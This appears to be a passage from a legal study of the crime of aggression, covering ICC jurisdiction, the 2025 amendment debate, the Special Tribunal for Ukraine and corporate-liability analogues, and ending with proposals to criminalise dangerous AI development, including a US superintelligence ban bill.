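States lodge opt-out declarations with the Court's Registrar, and few have needed to. Kenya, which had not ratified the amendments, lodged one in 2015 after what it described as difficult internal discussions caused by the amendments' lack of clarity. Guatemala announced in December 2017 that it would reaffirm its refusal at the appropriate time. On the narrow view, neither state needs a declaration until it ratifies.

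The table shows the practical result when one member attacks another and the Security Council has not referred the case. The broad-view column follows Liechtenstein's chart. The attacking state has not opted out, except in the last row.

| Attacking state | State attacked | Aggression, broad view | Aggression, paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified | Ratified | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| Ratified | Not ratified | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
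| Not ratified | Ratified | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Not ratified | Not ratified | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Opted out | Either | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |

The Court has 125 members, 49 of which have ratified the aggression amendments. There are 15,500 possible pairs of an attacking member and a member under attack. If no state opted out, the broad view would give the Court jurisdiction over 9,800 of these pairs, or 63 per cent. Under paragraph 2, it would have jurisdiction over 2,352, or 15 per cent. Some pairs are more likely to go to war than others, so these percentages measure legal coverage, not the likelihood of cases.

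In December 2017 Liechtenstein had ratified the aggression amendments and France had not. Under the terms adopted that month, the Court could not try French ministers for aggression if France invaded Liechtenstein. If Liechtenstein invaded France, its leaders would also be exempt, because the crime would take place on French territory. With or without this limit, attacks by or against non-members stay outside the Court's jurisdiction over aggression unless the Security Council refers them.

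## 2022–2026: the invasion of Ukraine, the failed amendment and the Special Tribunal

Six days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the UN General Assembly deplored it "in the strongest terms" as aggression in breach of the UN Charter. The ICC's jurisdiction over the crime of aggression had been active for more than three years. Few wars since 1945 have fitted the definition so plainly, but the Prosecutor could not open an aggression case.

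### Why the Court can try war crimes in Ukraine but not the invasion

Neither Russia nor Ukraine was a member of the Court in February 2022, but Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction by declaration. Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that such a declaration gives the Court jurisdiction over every crime in its statute except aggression, whatever the nationality of the accused. The judges could therefore issue the warrant against Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children. In 2024 they issued warrants over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network against Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister at the time of the invasion, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

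In 2022, article 15 bis(5) barred an aggression case on two grounds, because the accused were nationals of a non-member and the attack took place on a non-member's territory. Ukraine removed the second obstacle when it became a member on 1 January 2025, having also ratified the Kampala amendments. The first will remain as long as Russia is not a member. The Security Council could refer the invasion to the Court under article 15 ter, but Russia would veto the referral.

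The Court can thus try Shoigu for how Russian forces fought but not for his part in the decision to send them. Killing an enemy soldier in combat is not normally a war crime, so nobody is held responsible at the ICC for the deaths of Ukrainian soldiers killed defending their country in ordinary fighting. Aggression is the only crime in the Court's statute that covers the invasion itself, which led to those deaths.

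### The proposal to treat aggression like the other crimes

The review that the Kampala conference had promised was due in July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu used it to propose what they called harmonisation. They submitted their text to the UN Secretary-General on 4 April 2025, and it is annexed to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025).

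The proposal would have replaced only paragraphs 4 and 5 of article 15 bis, which contain the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members, and left the definition of the crime, including the leadership clause, unchanged. The Court could then have acted if either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused had ratified the aggression amendments or accepted jurisdiction by declaration. The victim state's acceptance alone would have been enough, as it is for war crimes.

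If all 49 states that had ratified the Kampala amendments had also accepted this text, and it had worked as its sponsors intended, the Court would have had jurisdiction over the same attacks between members as under the broad view. The larger change was that leaders of states outside the treaty could have been tried for attacking any member that had accepted the amendments. According to Trahan's *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada*, governments pursued a separate tribunal for Ukraine because they feared that an amendment would come too late and could not apply retroactively.

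The proposal had broad support. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) lists 37 states in a "Group of Friends" of the proposal. Most are European, but the group also includes Chile, Guatemala, Palestine, Sierra Leone, Timor-Leste, Vanuatu and Zambia. Bardelle's *A Historic Chance Missed* reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, Senegal and Uruguay also spoke in favour at the special session, held in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Trahan, who runs a campaign for the reform, says small and medium-sized states support it because they fear becoming victims of aggression and want the Court to have more power over the crime.

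### What France, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Japan objected to

In a draft resolution of 27 June 2025, the five states asked the members to agree that "additional time is required to allow for further dialogue", with the aim of reaching consensus. They did not argue that leaders should escape trial for aggression. They wanted the session to begin by examining why so many members had not ratified the Kampala amendments and what difficulties the others had met in putting them into national law. A review conference would consider the proposal only when two-thirds of the members had ratified the amendments. The draft also recalled the Security Council's role in determining acts of aggression and the primary responsibility of national courts, and it cited the paragraph of the 2017 resolution that exempted members that had not ratified.

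In the debates they also argued that there was too little time, that governments would have to change their own criminal codes, and that there was no consensus. According to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom maintained that a special session was not the place to settle such a serious matter.

The two-thirds condition would have required 84 ratifications. The total had risen from 35 at the end of 2017 to 49 in July 2025, and at that pace reaching 84 would have taken nearly nineteen more years. Bardelle, whose organisation had campaigned for the reform, saw the draft as an attempt to delay the reform indefinitely. The five later softened the condition so that members would meet again after seven years even without the required ratifications.

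Their legal doubts have more merit than their timetable. Members disagreed about how the amendment could become law, as they had at Kampala. Supporters stressed that it changed only jurisdiction, which suggested that the general rule in article 121(4) applied. Under that rule, an amendment binds every member once seven-eighths have ratified, so states could have been bound to the new jurisdiction before they had accepted the definition of the crime. Liechtenstein, which drafted the accompanying resolution, avoided this problem by letting the amendment take effect for each state as it ratified, and states outside the Kampala amendments could accept both packages together. But article 121(5), which works in this way, applies to amendments of the articles that list and define the crimes, and this was an amendment to article 15 bis.

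Some delegations replied that the members could design their own procedure, as the Kampala conference had done. Others argued that only a decision by consensus could count as an agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. If they were right, the five states had a legal as well as a tactical reason to insist on consensus, because an amendment adopted over their objections would have rested on a disputed procedure.

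Underlying the procedural dispute was a long-standing disagreement over whether a state must accept the Court's jurisdiction over aggression before its leaders can be tried for it. Under the proposal, a French or British minister could have faced trial if the country attacked had accepted that jurisdiction, even though France or the United Kingdom had not. The final resolution includes the opponents' position that the existing rules "reflect a balance agreed at Kampala and confirmed in 2017".

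Trahan calls it "extraordinarily hypocritical" for these five states to resist the amendment while backing a tribunal for Russians. They could answer that governments had examined Russia's invasion before anyone set up a court for it, since the General Assembly had condemned it by name. The amendment, they could add, would have given a prosecutor a standing power over wars nobody had yet judged. This difference is real, but the argument amounts to preferring that governments choose which aggressors face trial. The five also cannot rely on a principle that the aggressor's state must consent, since Russia has not consented to the tribunal for Ukraine.

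### Three days in New York

The amendment's supporters could have called a vote, but would have needed two-thirds of all members, or 84 votes. According to Bardelle, more than 20 members were absent, so supporters would have needed about four-fifths of those present. The 37 "friends" and the seven other supporters he names total 44, a little over half the required votes, although other delegations also spoke in favour. Many supporters were also unwilling to break consensus while the Court was under attack. According to an addendum that the ICC Assembly of States Parties issued two days before the session, several delegations saw consensus as the only acceptable basis for a decision.

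Brazil, Australia, Mali and Uganda had also voiced hesitation or opposition. The United States attended as an observer. It had sanctioned the Court's prosecutor in February and four of its judges in June, and it threatened further measures unless the Court dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis. China, also an observer, argued that only the Security Council could decide that aggression had occurred.

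On 9 July the members adopted a compromise by consensus. They committed to strengthening the Court's power to try aggression and agreed to hold a special session in New York in 2029 to consider the proposal and other possible routes. They will review progress at a meeting of up to two days in 2027, and a new subgroup will report every year until then. Members could not agree that a gap in jurisdiction existed, and recorded only that many of them took that view.

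The amendment is therefore postponed, and its text will be the starting point in 2029. But the members are not obliged to adopt it then, and the states that objected in 2025 will have the same leverage unless supporters are prepared to win a vote.

### Ukrainian courts and the question of who can commit the crime

Ukraine could prosecute aggression on its own soil without an international court, because Article 437 of its criminal code punishes planning, preparing, starting and waging an aggressive war. The article had no leadership clause when Russia first sent forces into the country in 2014. In 2016 a Kyiv court convicted two captured Russian servicemen, Aleksandr Aleksandrov and Yevgeny Yerofeyev, of waging aggressive war, among other offences, and sentenced each to 14 years. Neither man had any say in Russian policy. In 2019 another Kyiv court convicted Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor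 Yanukovych, in his absence, of treason and of complicity in Russia's aggressive war.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court's Grand Chamber, which settles points of law for the lower courts, read a leadership requirement into article 437, so an ordinary fighter does not commit the crime by taking part in the war. The judges held that a person does not need formal office to qualify. His official powers or his actual position in society are enough if they let him effectively control or direct political or military action, as in article 8 bis. The same is true if they let him exert substantial influence on political, military, economic, financial or information processes, at home or abroad, or direct particular areas of political or military action.

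The second and third possibilities make the Ukrainian test much wider than the one in the Rome Statute. It is also wider than the "shape or influence" standard that negotiators rejected before Kampala, because it covers influence over the economy and the media as well as over policy. An arms manufacturer or the owner of a television network could meet it without giving an order to a minister. Read literally, the test does not require the influence to concern the war. To avoid convicting a banker merely for being powerful, a court would have to rely on the other elements of the crime, such as planning or waging the war and knowing its nature.

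The ruling shows that judges can add a leadership clause to an offence whose wording has none, and that they may define it differently from the treaty. The earlier convictions suggest that, until a court or legislature sets this limit, prosecutors who cannot arrest the leaders may charge soldiers instead.

Ukraine had reasons not to leave Russia's most senior leaders to its own courts. A conviction in the courts of the country under attack would have persuaded fewer governments than one by an international tribunal. Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, known as the "troika", also have personal immunity from foreign national courts, even when the charge is an international crime. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in its 2002 *Arrest Warrant* judgment, which ordered Belgium to cancel a warrant against the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign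 minister.

### The Special Tribunal's leadership test

On 25 June 2025 Ukraine's president and the secretary general of the Council of Europe signed an agreement to create the Special Tribunal. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had expelled Russia in March 2022. The Tribunal's Statute, annexed to the agreement, gives it power over "persons who bear the greatest responsibility for the crime of aggression against Ukraine". That power is based on Ukraine's jurisdiction over its territory, so the Tribunal does not need Russia's consent. Its jurisdiction has no starting date, so it can examine the seizure of Crimea in 2014.

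Article 2 of the Statute repeats almost word for word the definition of the crime in article 8 bis, including the leadership clause. It omits the list of seven acts but directs the judges to consider the 1974 General Assembly resolution that the list came from, as well as the resolutions on Ukraine. It also provides that a manifest violation of the Charter in this context counts as a "war of aggression". The Statute does not explain this phrase, but the phrase ties the charge to the wording of Nuremberg and of Ukraine's code, which would help the prosecution if a defendant argued that the modern definition did not bind Russians.

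Article 4 of the Special Tribunal's statute repeats the leadership clause in article 25(3 bis) of the Rome Statute. Only a person able to control or direct a state's action can be responsible, and only if he "planned, instigated, ordered or committed" the crime or attempted to commit it. The list omits aiding and abetting, which the Rome Statute includes. The long dispute over whether an industrialist can be an accomplice to aggression will therefore matter little here, because he would have to meet the leadership test and have done more than help.

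The clause refers to "a State" without naming Russia, so the Tribunal could also try leaders of Belarus, which let Russian forces attack from its territory. Ukrainian officials have mentioned North Korea as another possibility.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has named seven people who he says should face trial, and the list is a good test of the leadership clause. The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* lists Putin, Shoigu, Gerasimov, Alexander Bortnikov of the FSB security service, Viktor Zolotov of the National Guard, Dmitry Medvedev and Nikolai Patrushev. The clause most clearly covers Putin. Shoigu and Gerasimov ran the armed forces, so the words "military action" should cover them too, although in 1948 the High Command judges acquitted generals who had only carried out a policy.

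Medvedev and Patrushev are harder to bring within the leadership clause. In February 2022 they were deputy chairman and secretary of Russia's Security Council, which advises the president. If Putin took the decision alone and they only encouraged him, they had influence but not the control the clause requires. The clause therefore reaches fewer people when one man dominates a state more completely. The Ukrainian Grand Chamber's test would easily cover both men, but under article 3 the Special Tribunal may turn to Ukraine's criminal law only when its own Statute and international law do not settle the question. The prosecutor will have to prove how decisions were really made in the Kremlin, probably without access to its records.

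### Serving leaders and trials in absence

Functional immunity, one of two kinds the Statute deals with, covers an official's acts on behalf of the state and continues after he leaves office. Article 23(4) removes it altogether. Without that rule hardly anyone could be tried, because planning a war is an official act.

Personal immunity protects the troika while they hold office. The term "personal immunity" does not appear in the Statute, but under article 23(5) the Pre-Trial Judge "shall not confirm the indictment" of a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and must suspend the proceedings until that person leaves office or the state waives the protection.

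| Stage | Serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister | Any other leader |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Allowed, without measures of constraint | Allowed |
| Publishing the charges | Allowed, without measures of constraint | Allowed |
| Confirming the indictment | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Arrest warrant | Not allowed | Allowed after confirmation |
| Trial in absence | Not allowed | Allowed after confirmation, on conditions |

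The last row matters most, because no one expects Russia to hand anybody over. The ICC cannot hold a trial unless the accused is present. The Special Tribunal can try an absent defendant when the interests of justice require it, provided that he has unequivocally waived his right to attend or that the Tribunal has taken all reasonable steps to bring him to court and inform him of the charges. He must have a lawyer, whom the Tribunal appoints if he does not choose one. If convicted, he has a right to a new trial in his presence, unless he waives that right in writing or accepts the judgment.

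Article 28 allows a trial in absentia only after a judge has confirmed the indictment, and a judge cannot confirm Putin's while he is president. Of the seven men on Sybiha's list, only Putin belongs to the troika, so the other six could be tried in absentia as soon as the Tribunal is working. The first cases would therefore not include Putin, and he has a further reason never to leave office.

Iryna Mudra, deputy head of Ukraine's presidential office, presented "No immunities for aggressors" as an achievement of the final text when she announced it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Final version of statute of Special Tribunal for Crime of Aggression* reports that claim along with her acknowledgement that verdicts on the troika would have to wait until they had left office. Her claim is accurate only in the sense that the immunity is temporary. Her statement that the prosecutor can publish charges against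 them is better supported. A suspended case may go slightly further than published charges. Under article 25(2), the judge suspends a case against a serving leader if "satisfied" that the evidence is sufficient and otherwise dismisses it, so a suspension would imply that a judge had found reasonable grounds to believe that the president had committed aggression. Article 23(5) is less clear on this point because it simply orders a suspension.

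Lawyers had disagreed about whether this concession was necessary. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Immunities and a Special Tribunal for Ukraine* (2023) described the case law as "often sparse and not settled". A Just Security article published before the Statute argued that personal immunity bars prosecution only in foreign national courts, and that an international tribunal could try the troika while they were in office. The *Arrest Warrant* judgment gives this argument some support, since it accepted that serving ministers may face "certain international criminal courts". ICC appeal judges reached the same result in 2019 in a case about Sudan's president.

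It is uncertain whether the Special Tribunal is an international court of that kind. Critics could argue that its power comes from Ukraine's territorial jurisdiction, that Ukraine's own courts could not try Putin, and that an agreement with a European organisation cannot give Ukraine a power it never had. In *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*, Quénivet (2026) defends the Statute as consistent with the *Arrest Warrant* judgment. She is clearly right about personal immunity, because the drafters kept it. Functional immunity is less certain. The judgment mentioned foreign courts trying former ministers only for private acts, or for acts before or after their time in office, and an invasion ordered in office is neither. To try retired leaders, the Tribunal will have to rely on being an international court or on an exception for international crimes.

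The Statute gives leaders more protection than the Rome Statute does in one respect, because article 27 of the Rome Statute lets the ICC try a serving head of state for crimes within its jurisdiction. Both courts can pursue the same person, but if that person is in the ICC's detention centre, the ICC's case goes first.

### Ten ratifications and a threshold that is higher than sixteen

The Council of Europe needed a second instrument to fund and administer the Tribunal. It chose an Enlarged Partial Agreement, which lets some of its members carry out a project with interested non-members. On 15 May 2026, in Chișinău, 34 member states, the European Union, Australia and Costa Rica adopted the agreement and declared that they intended to join it, subject to their domestic procedures (Council of Europe, *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers*, 2026). Hungary, Serbia, Slovakia and Turkey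 were not among them. Georgia refused to take part, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation*.

By 25 November 2026 the number of intended participants had risen to 39. On that day Ukraine's parliament approved the agreement with 293 votes, making Ukraine the tenth participant to complete its procedures. The first nine were Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

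Press reports put the requirement at sixteen, and Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia* quotes Sybiha as writing that the Tribunal needed "six more ratifications or more". The "or more" matters because the May decision requires a number "higher than 16", which means at least seventeen, so at least seven more were needed. The participants must also find the budget acceptable, and every major contributor must agree before the agreement takes effect. France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which are likely to pay much of the cost, had not finished their procedures in November.

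Even then the Tribunal will not be able to try anyone immediately. In its first phase it will only appoint core staff and a roster of 15 judges, who will elect a president and adopt rules of procedure. That phase cannot begin until the Tribunal has the money for its establishment and first year, and pledges for two more years. Moving to the second phase, when it acquires its full judicial structure, requires an agreement with the host state and a two-thirds vote that includes all the major contributors. The Netherlands agreed in July 2026 to host the working Tribunal in The Hague as well as the preparatory stage, according to LB.ua's *Україна приєдналася до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу щодо російської агресії* (2026), and the European Union has provided 10 million euros for preparations. Ukraine expects work to start in 2027. A first trial would come later, and a few large governments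 could still delay it by declining to pay.

### Why the ICC has had no aggression case

The ICC's members recorded in July 2025 that no investigation of aggression had taken place since the activation decision. The Security Council has never referred a case of aggression to the Court. In November 2026 the Kyiv Independent still described the Special Tribunal as the first effort since Nuremberg and Tokyo to prosecute a country's leaders for a war of aggression.

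No case has got as far as the leadership clause, so the absence of trials is not evidence that limiting the crime to leaders prevents prosecution, or that the clause works. The rules on jurisdiction stopped the Ukrainian case before any prosecutor had to ask who controlled the Russian state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a member state, accuses Rwanda of aggression in its east, but the same rules would block that case because Rwanda has not joined the ICC. No ICC judge has decided how far down a government the clause reaches, whether it covers advisers, or what proof of control is enough.

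The clause may still have influenced the rules that blocked these cases. Soldiers and militia commanders can be tried for war crimes as well as ministers, but the clause limits aggression to leaders, the kind of people who instruct the delegates negotiating the rules. That would help to explain why governments asked for more protection over aggression than they had accepted for the other crimes. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1998 the same governments accepted that presidents could be tried for genocide and war crimes.

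By contrast, governments have argued little over the leadership clause itself. The sponsors of the 2025 amendment left it unchanged, and France and the United Kingdom, which fought over jurisdiction in 2017 and again in 2025, have both backed a tribunal whose Statute includes the clause twice.

Putin ordered the 2022 invasion when the ICC had no power to try him for aggression, so his decision does not show whether a serious possibility of trial would deter a leader.

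## Whom company offences and proposed AI crimes hold responsible

No court has yet applied the Rome Statute's leadership clause in an aggression trial, but national courts have been deciding for more than eighty years who in a company is liable for its offences. An American doctrine on food and drug offences makes executives easier to convict but leaves their subordinates liable too. A British banking offence is closer to the crime of aggression, because only a bank's senior managers can commit it as principals. Most proposed international crimes of mass endangerment have no such limit. A bill now before the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI seems to limit liability only within companies.

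### The American responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, sending adulterated or mislabelled drugs to another state is a crime even if nobody intended it. Buffalo Pharmacal, a New York company, bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, over three shipments. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, although the government had not shown that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs.

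The Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the offence extended to everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. He accepted that this could be hard on a person who had done nothing consciously wrong, but said Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out what their company was shipping rather than on customers who could not protect themselves. He left it to prosecutors, trial judges and juries to decide which employees had a responsible share. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt should be personal and that Congress had not clearly made officers liable for their company's offences.

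The Court returned to the question in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and the government wrote to Park about both. His staff told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents there again in March 1972. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he had every reason to trust. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him 50 dollars on each of five counts.

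The Supreme Court upheld this conviction too, by six votes to three. The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him "responsibility and authority" to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore, because the Court held that senior officers have a duty to look for violations and to set up systems to prevent them.

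Like the leadership clause in article 8 bis, this test starts from what a person's position allows him to do, but only the clause excludes everyone below the top. Under the test, a warehouse manager with authority over cleaning can be guilty alongside the president, and so can an employee who personally breaks the Act. The doctrine extends liability upwards to people far from the violation.

A first offence without fraud carries at most a year in prison, and light penalties are one reason courts have tolerated convictions without proof of knowledge. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg producer, to three months each over eggs that had given thousands of people salmonella. They argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for men who had not known the eggs were contaminated. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, and one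 of the two judges in the majority did so on the basis that the DeCosters had been negligent.

If courts applied the doctrine to a frontier developer, prosecutors would not have to prove what each director knew, which was the difficulty Judge Hebert saw in the Farben case. A chief executive with the power to stop a model's release could not defend himself by saying that he never received the test results. But the doctrine applies only if the company has broken a safety rule. Judges who accept conviction without knowledge for a misdemeanour would also be much less likely to accept it for a crime of risking catastrophe, which would carry long sentences and heavy stigma.

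### Directors, managers and a bookshop

Many British statutes make a company's officers liable by another route. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if the company commits an offence with his consent or connivance, or because of his neglect. An officer can be guilty under this section only if the company has committed an offence, just as a leader can be guilty of aggression only if a state has committed an act of aggression.

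The word "manager" raises the same difficulty as "control or direct", since thousands of employees have it in their job titles. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in *R v Boal* (1992), a case under a similar provision in a fire safety law. Francis Boal was assistant general manager of Foyles, a London bookshop, and was in charge when fire officers found serious breaches. The court quashed his convictions, holding that Parliament had meant to cover only people with both the power and the responsibility to decide the company's policy and strategy. British judges developed this leadership test for companies independently of the law of aggression.

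### Section 36: an offence for a bank's senior managers

Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS had to be rescued in 2008, and no senior manager of either bank stood trial for its collapse. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses, recommended an offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. It wanted to confine the offence to people in designated senior posts, so that they could have no doubt it applied to them. The Commission warned that convictions would be hard to obtain.

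Parliament enacted a version of the offence as section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which came into force in March 2016. The prosecution must prove that:

1. the accused was a senior manager of a bank, building society or major investment firm;
2. he took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take steps he could have taken to prevent it;
3. he was aware at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail;
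4. his conduct fell "far below what could reasonably be expected" of someone in his position;
5. carrying out the decision did cause the institution to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. An institution counts as having failed if it becomes insolvent or if the Bank of England uses its legal powers to rescue it, so a bank can fail in this sense without any depositor losing money.

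Senior managers are people who perform functions designated by the regulators, such as those of chief executive, finance director and head of risk. The regulators must approve each of them in advance, so in most cases a court would not need to investigate who really held power, which would be a central issue in an aggression trial. But someone who dominates a bank informally, without any arrangement that gives him a senior function, might escape liability. The word "effectively" in article 8 bis allows a court to convict someone who controls a state in this way.

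Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under section 36. This is weak evidence against the offence, because it does not cover decisions made before 2016 and few British banks have failed since. The UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank probably met the definition of failure in March 2023, when the Bank of England used its powers to sell it to HSBC for one pound. But customers had withdrawn their money because the American parent was collapsing, so a prosecutor would have struggled to trace the failure to a decision by a British manager. Causation will be hard to prove in most cases, because banks usually fail after years of decisions by many people and a change in the market.

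Section 36 restricts who can be a principal but does not mention accomplices, which leaves the kind of gap that article 25(3 bis) closes for aggression. Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, a court in England and Wales can try anyone who aids an indictable offence as a principal, and the courts have accepted that a person may be an accomplice to an offence they could not commit themselves. In principle, then, a junior risk analyst or an outside consultant who knowingly helped a senior manager take a reckless decision could be charged.

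For AI, the fifth element is the greatest obstacle. A country can wait for a bank to fail and then put its managers on trial, because the courts will still be there. An offence that applies only after a catastrophe is of little use if the catastrophe might destroy the courts or the people they serve.

### Ecocide: a crime of danger that anyone could commit

In June 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute as a fifth crime. Philippe Sands, a British barrister, and Dior Fall Sow, a Senegalese former prosecutor, chaired the panel. It defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime in September 2024 to the Court's members, who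 have not adopted it.

Ecocide would be complete when the accused commits the act with the necessary knowledge, even if the environmental damage never follows. It would therefore punish the creation of danger, as an AI risk crime would have to do. The accused would only need to know that the damage was substantially likely, whereas the Rome Statute normally requires a person to intend a result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

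The definition has no leadership clause, and the panel's commentary does not appear to explain why. The most likely reason is that private companies cause much of the damage the panel had in mind, so a clause limited to people who direct states would have excluded the obvious defendants. The drafters could have written a clause about people who direct companies instead, but it is unclear whether they considered it. Under this text, the executive who approves an unsafe dam, the engineer who signs the drawings and the foreman who opens the valves could all be principals if they had the required knowledge. The Statute's ordinary rules on accomplices would apply to everyone else involved.

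Executives would also face liability for what their staff did. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a civilian superior is responsible for crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he knew of them, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and failed to take the measures in his power. A company director can be such a superior. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, who ran a tea factory, of genocide, partly because of his authority over factory employees who joined in massacres. International law can thus reach company directors without a leadership clause, and the clause adds protection for the people who work for them.

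The definition's test for "wanton" acts would be awkward to copy for AI. An act is wanton only if the accused recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Frontier developers expect enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, and a court would have to weigh these against a disputed chance of disaster. The test for unlawful acts requires no weighing, but it applies only where a law already prohibits the conduct.

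### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime she called postericide, which would cover intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She argued that international criminal law exists to protect humanity from the gravest wrongs. If destroying one people is an international crime, she reasoned, wrongfully exposing all present and future people to near extinction should be one too.

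The words "fit to" make postericide a crime of conduct, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a catastrophe. Recklessness would cover a person who did not want to harm anyone but knowingly took an unjustified risk.

McKinnon's definition does not restrict the offence to people in any office. In a 2019 *UNESCO Courier* article, she suggested that prosecutors might begin with the well-funded network of organisations that promote climate change denial. The people in her examples influence policy and public opinion, but many are outside government, and the "control or direct" standard would exclude most of them. She also says little about the employees of such organisations. A reckless junior researcher could meet the definition, and only a prosecutor's discretion or a strict reading of "fit to bring about" would spare him a trial.

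That phrase would be hard to apply to AI. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance that badly aligned AI will end humanity's prospects within a century. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but a prosecutor would have to show that one company's decision to train or release one model was itself fit to cause near extinction. Expert witnesses would disagree about that even if they accepted Ord's estimate.

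### An AI moratorium and the example of the ICC

Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University writing on the blog Opinio Juris in February 2025, asked how states could enforce a treaty that halted dangerous AI development, for example by capping the computing power developers may use. People who discuss such treaties usually look to nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates as models. He points out that those bodies deal mainly with governments, while private companies are likely to do most AI development. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on persons other than states, so he thinks treaty designers should study it.

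He draws three lessons from the Court's design and history. The first is complementarity, the priority that article 17 gives to genuine national proceedings. He also recommends the detailed duties to cooperate in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, because a developer's staff, offices and data centres may be in different countries. The third lesson is that an AI body could expect accusations of regional bias and intrusion on sovereignty, like those that have damaged the Court. He wants international oversight because a company might otherwise do forbidden work in a lax jurisdiction and sell the results in a strict one.

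Pearce does not propose a new international crime, because he thinks it politically improbable that states would put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. He also accepts that the ICC tries individuals, whereas companies are the likelier subjects of an AI treaty. He has in mind a penalty like the fines in the European Union's AI Act, which reach 35 million euros or more for prohibited uses of AI. He does not discuss a leadership clause, and a treaty that fined only companies would not need one.

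He is too optimistic about complementarity, which he says could spare drafters from constructing "a jurisdiction regime from scratch". The principle determines whether a national court or the ICC should take a case that both have power to hear, but it does not give the ICC that power. The states at Kampala already had complementarity to rely on and still nearly failed to agree on whose leaders the Court could try. The duties in Part 9 have a similar limit, because they bind only states that have joined. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have not.

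### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed proposal to imprison people for building dangerous AI is a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

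The definition of superintelligence changed slightly between those dates. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

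The broadest prohibition concerns systems that show signs of where they might lead. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The list includes:

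- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

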